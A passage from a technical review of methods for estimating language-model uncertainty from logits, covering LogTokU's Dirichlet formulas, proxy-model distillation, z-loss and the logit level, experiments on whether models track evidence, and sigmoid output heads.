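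LogTokU tries to tell these cases apart with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. The distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each candidate, and these parameters work much like counts. Counts of 5 and 5 give the same estimated probabilities as counts of 500 and 500, but the larger counts leave much less doubt about those estimates.

At each token of an answer, LogTokU takes the $K$ largest logits and uses them directly as the counts, with a total of $\alpha_0$. It then calculates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the probability vectors in the distribution, and it is high when several candidates have similar counts:

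$$AU = \psi(\alpha_0+1) - \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\psi(\alpha_k+1)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large numbers. Epistemic uncertainty is high when the counts are low overall:

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

In this method, high aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together indicate that the model hasn't learned the answer. High aleatoric uncertainty alone indicates that it has learned several answers. The table shows the formulas' results for two sets of logits that differ only by a constant added to every logit.

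| Top four logits | Softmax probability of the first | First candidate's share of the counts | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 5, 5 | 95% | 38% | 1.29 | 0.14 |
| 19, 15, 15, 15 | 95% | 30% | 1.36 | 0.06 |

Adding 10 to every logit more than halves the epistemic uncertainty. But LogTokU also drops the exponential, so a candidate with a softmax probability near 1 gets only 38% of the counts, and the aleatoric uncertainty is close to its maximum of 1.39 in both rows.

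Ma and colleagues scored each token's reliability as one divided by the product of the two uncertainties, and each answer by its least reliable tokens. On TruthfulQA, these scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 70% and 80% in six Llama models, 2.4 to 7.5 points higher than the best alternative, the entropy of the token probabilities. In a second test, a model labelled the emotion in a tweet and used its epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to add a second label. Llama 2 13B scored 86.2% with this method, compared with 74.9% for the best alternative.

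LogTokU uses the level of the logits and also replaces the exponential, so its gains could come from either change or both. Applying the same formulas after shifting every set of logits to a common level would separate the two effects.

### Borrowing another model's logits

Companies that sell access to a model often keep its logits private. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead used the logits of a small proxy model, Llama 3 3B. They collected ten typical answers from the large model to each of 100 prompts and trained the proxy to imitate them. They also trained a second network to distinguish the proxy's answers from the large model's, and trained the proxy to make its answers harder to distinguish. To estimate the uncertainty of a new answer, they ran the proxy over the answer's text and applied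 the LogTokU formulas to the proxy's logits.

The logits of a small proxy model trained to imitate GPT-4 predicted errors in GPT-4's TruthfulQA answers with an AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 66.1% for the best method based on repeated sampling. The same small model reached 77.8% without that training, so most of the advantage came from scoring the answers with another model. For Llama 2 70B, the proxy's logits predicted errors better than the large model's own logits did (80.2% against 72.2%). The proxy's scores measure the plausibility of an answer under a different model, so they give only weak support to the claim that the answering model's logits record the strength of its evidence.

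The study also compared LogTokU with token entropy on two models whose logits were available, using three sets of questions. LogTokU scored 5 to 9 points higher than entropy in three of the six comparisons and within one point of it in the other three.

### Why the level need not mean evidence

The main objection to LogTokU is that cross-entropy gives a model no reason to raise or lower all its logits together, so their level need not rise with the evidence. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, sets out the proof. If we add the same number $a$ to every logit, the slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is

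$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest.

Ma and colleagues anticipated this objection. They split the cross-entropy loss into one part that resembles the loss for training a Dirichlet model and another that restrains the size of the logits, and they argue that the level of the logits therefore affects training. Each part does depend on the level, but they always add up to the ordinary cross-entropy, so their effects on the level cancel.

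Something else must then set the average logit, and the training algorithm is one influence. Suppose the gradients for three tokens' logits are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to zero. Adam divides each update by the recent size of that token's gradients, which varies with how common the token is. If those sizes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the results are −1, 1 and 2. These add up to 2, and the step subtracts them, so the average logit falls.

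*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* links this drift to logit growth, which increases with higher learning rates and longer training. When the researchers replaced Adam with a simpler algorithm in the output layer only, the logits hardly grew and the final loss remained competitive. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well but have very different logit levels, so an absolute scale of evidence is hard to defend.

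Within a single model, the average logit could still rise and fall with the strength of the evidence in each context. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* notes that the average logit equals the dot product of the hidden vector and the average token vector, so it can vary with the context. It might be higher in familiar contexts, which would fit LogTokU's results, but cross-entropy doesn't train the model to make it higher there.

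Training a model to produce a Dirichlet distribution avoids this objection, because the loss then depends on the level. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) trains a student model on the outputs of a slow teacher that answers each question many times, for example with different prompts. If half the prompts give "positive" a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%, the same as if every prompt gave 50%. A student with a softmax can learn only this average, while a Dirichlet student can also learn how much the answers differ.

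They trained both kinds of student from Mistral 7B to classify text, and report that the students can match their teachers' predictions and uncertainty estimates. The Dirichlet students ran 11 to 36 times as fast as a teacher with several prompts. But disagreement between answers to different prompts doesn't reliably measure a shortage of evidence, since a model can give the same unfounded answer to every prompt.

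### How z-loss fixes the level

Z-loss, the penalty on the softmax denominator, removes the freedom that cross-entropy leaves. It adds this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda \left(\log \sum_j \exp(z_j)\right)^2$$

The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.0001, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also gives for the OLMo 2 models. For logits of 9, 5, 5 and 5, the log-sum-exp is 9.05 and the penalty is only 0.008. But adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy, so even a weak penalty can move the overall level of the logits over a long training run.

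The z-loss penalty is zero when the log-sum-exp of the logits is zero, for example at logits of about −0.05, −4.05, −4.05 and −4.05. Z-loss would move logits of −1, −5, −5 and −5 to the same values, so it doesn't make the overall level of the logits a measure of evidence.

Developers use z-loss mainly for numerical stability. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* gives an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The token with the larger logit should have a probability of 14.2%, but it gets 9.1% if the computer rounds 128.5 down to 128. Rounding errors of this size are less likely when the logits are close to zero.

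*Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015) credits an early version of the penalty to Andreas and Klein, whose aim was instead to relax normalisation. If the log-sum-exp is always zero, each logit is already a log-probability, so a program doesn't need to compute the softmax denominator.

This affects claim 1. When the log-sum-exp is exactly zero, a softmax over the whole vocabulary loses no information, because the logarithms of the probabilities are the logits. It also loses none if the model's average logit is always zero, because anyone with the full list of probabilities can take their logarithms and subtract the average to recover every logit. In both cases, restricting the answer to a few options and rescaling their probabilities still loses information.

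In practice, z-loss doesn't hold the logits' level exactly constant, and it also changes the gaps between them. It pushes each logit in proportion to its probability, so it acts mostly on the most probable tokens. *ECHO* (2026) used it to test whether rising logits cause vocabulary collapse, a failure of preference training. The strongest penalty lowered the log-sum-exp from 76.0 to 30.5 and the relative height of the top logit from 70.0 to 28.2, but did not prevent the collapse.

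### Does the network keep track of its evidence?

Reading the logits differently helps only if the network has recorded how much evidence it has. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no preference gives heads a probability of 50% after seeing one head in two tosses, and also after seeing 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second, because the second estimate rests on more evidence.

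The study gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts. It then added new tosses, usually 16, and used the change in the model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. This number should be 64 in both cases.

| How the model got the 64 tosses | What they were worth |
|---|---|
| Full record | 20 to 53 tosses |
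| Summary of the counts | 9 to 151 tosses |
| Either form, after written reasoning (three models) | 58 to 67 tosses |

The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Excess scale doesn't easily explain the errors, because the calculation divides the effect of the old tosses by the effect of the new ones, so anything that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models store the amount of evidence in their hidden vectors. They took the difference between the hidden vectors for records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to the vectors for a short record. In Llama 3.1 8B, the short record was then worth 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a real record of 64. Copying hidden vectors from the end of a long record into a short one also failed to transfer the long record's weight. They propose that these models do not store a count of the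 evidence but estimate its strength again from the text each time they use it.

If that is right, the softmax can't be removing the count, and no other output function would recover it. But the experiment covers only evidence in the prompt, and a model may handle knowledge from training differently. The count could also exist in a form that the two failed interventions didn't reach.

### Confidence that affects what a model does

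Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models have an internal signal of confidence and use it. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured its confidence from its token probabilities, at a best temperature of 4.1. They then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. The model abstained on 57% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it abstained, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic.

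To test for a causal effect, researchers changed the hidden vectors of Gemma 3 27B as it answered. They took the average difference between its hidden vectors on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. Subtracting this difference raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%. The researchers chose the questions by how strongly the model preferred answering, which makes the result less surprising. The difference may partly encode that preference instead of confidence in the facts.

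Another of their measurements bears more directly on claim 1. They trained linear predictors on Gemma's hidden vectors from just before it answered. These predictors explained 58% of the variation in its token-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence, and much of what they captured about one measure was missing from the other. The hidden vectors therefore contained more information about the model's confidence than its token probabilities did.

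In one study, the hidden vectors predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the token probabilities. If normalisation had removed useful information about the strength of the evidence, the hidden vectors should have done better. However, every question had a right option, so the study didn't test questions where all the options are bad. The predictor was also linear, and a more complex one might find a signal that it missed.

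### Replacing the softmax at the output

A sigmoid output gives each token its own score between 0 and 1, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) replaced the softmax with a sigmoid output in translation models and improved translation quality in all six language directions they tested. They wanted to let several valid translations score highly at once, which corrects too little confidence rather than too much.

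With the same aim, Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, added a second output layer with sigmoids to existing models of up to 7 billion parameters, which they left unchanged. They trained the new layer to give a high score to the actual next token and low scores to ten randomly chosen others, excluding tokens to which the softmax gave high probability, since these might also be correct. The models still generated text with the original softmax, and the new layer was used only to estimate the quality of that text.

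For translations by the 7-billion-parameter Tower model into nine languages, the correlation between the score and an automatic quality rating averaged 0.16 with the softmax and 0.48 with the sigmoids. An earlier method by the same researchers, which adds up the softmax probabilities of all the leading tokens, averaged 0.45, so softmax probabilities alone can provide about nine-tenths of the improvement.

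Using sigmoids also doesn't by itself ensure that a model gives every token a low score when all the candidates are poor. Ordinary text has a correct next token at every position, so it contains no examples where every score should be low. The model would need other training data to learn this, such as questions that offer only wrong answers.

Sparse alternatives to the softmax, which give weak candidates a probability of exactly zero, are even less promising for claim 1. Sparsemax, for example, is also shift invariant, and its probabilities add up to one. With two candidates, it gives the one with the higher logit 100% once the gap between their logits reaches 1, whereas the softmax gives it 73% at that gap.

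No one seems to have run the most direct test of an alternative output function, which is to train two large language models on the same text, one with a softmax and one with sigmoids or a sparse function, and compare their calibration at equal accuracy. Dinh and Niehues come closest, but the inputs to their sigmoid layer are hidden vectors that a softmax model had already learned to produce. They also report correlations with quality and prediction losses instead of calibration errors, so their results don't show whether models trained without a softmax would be less overconfident.
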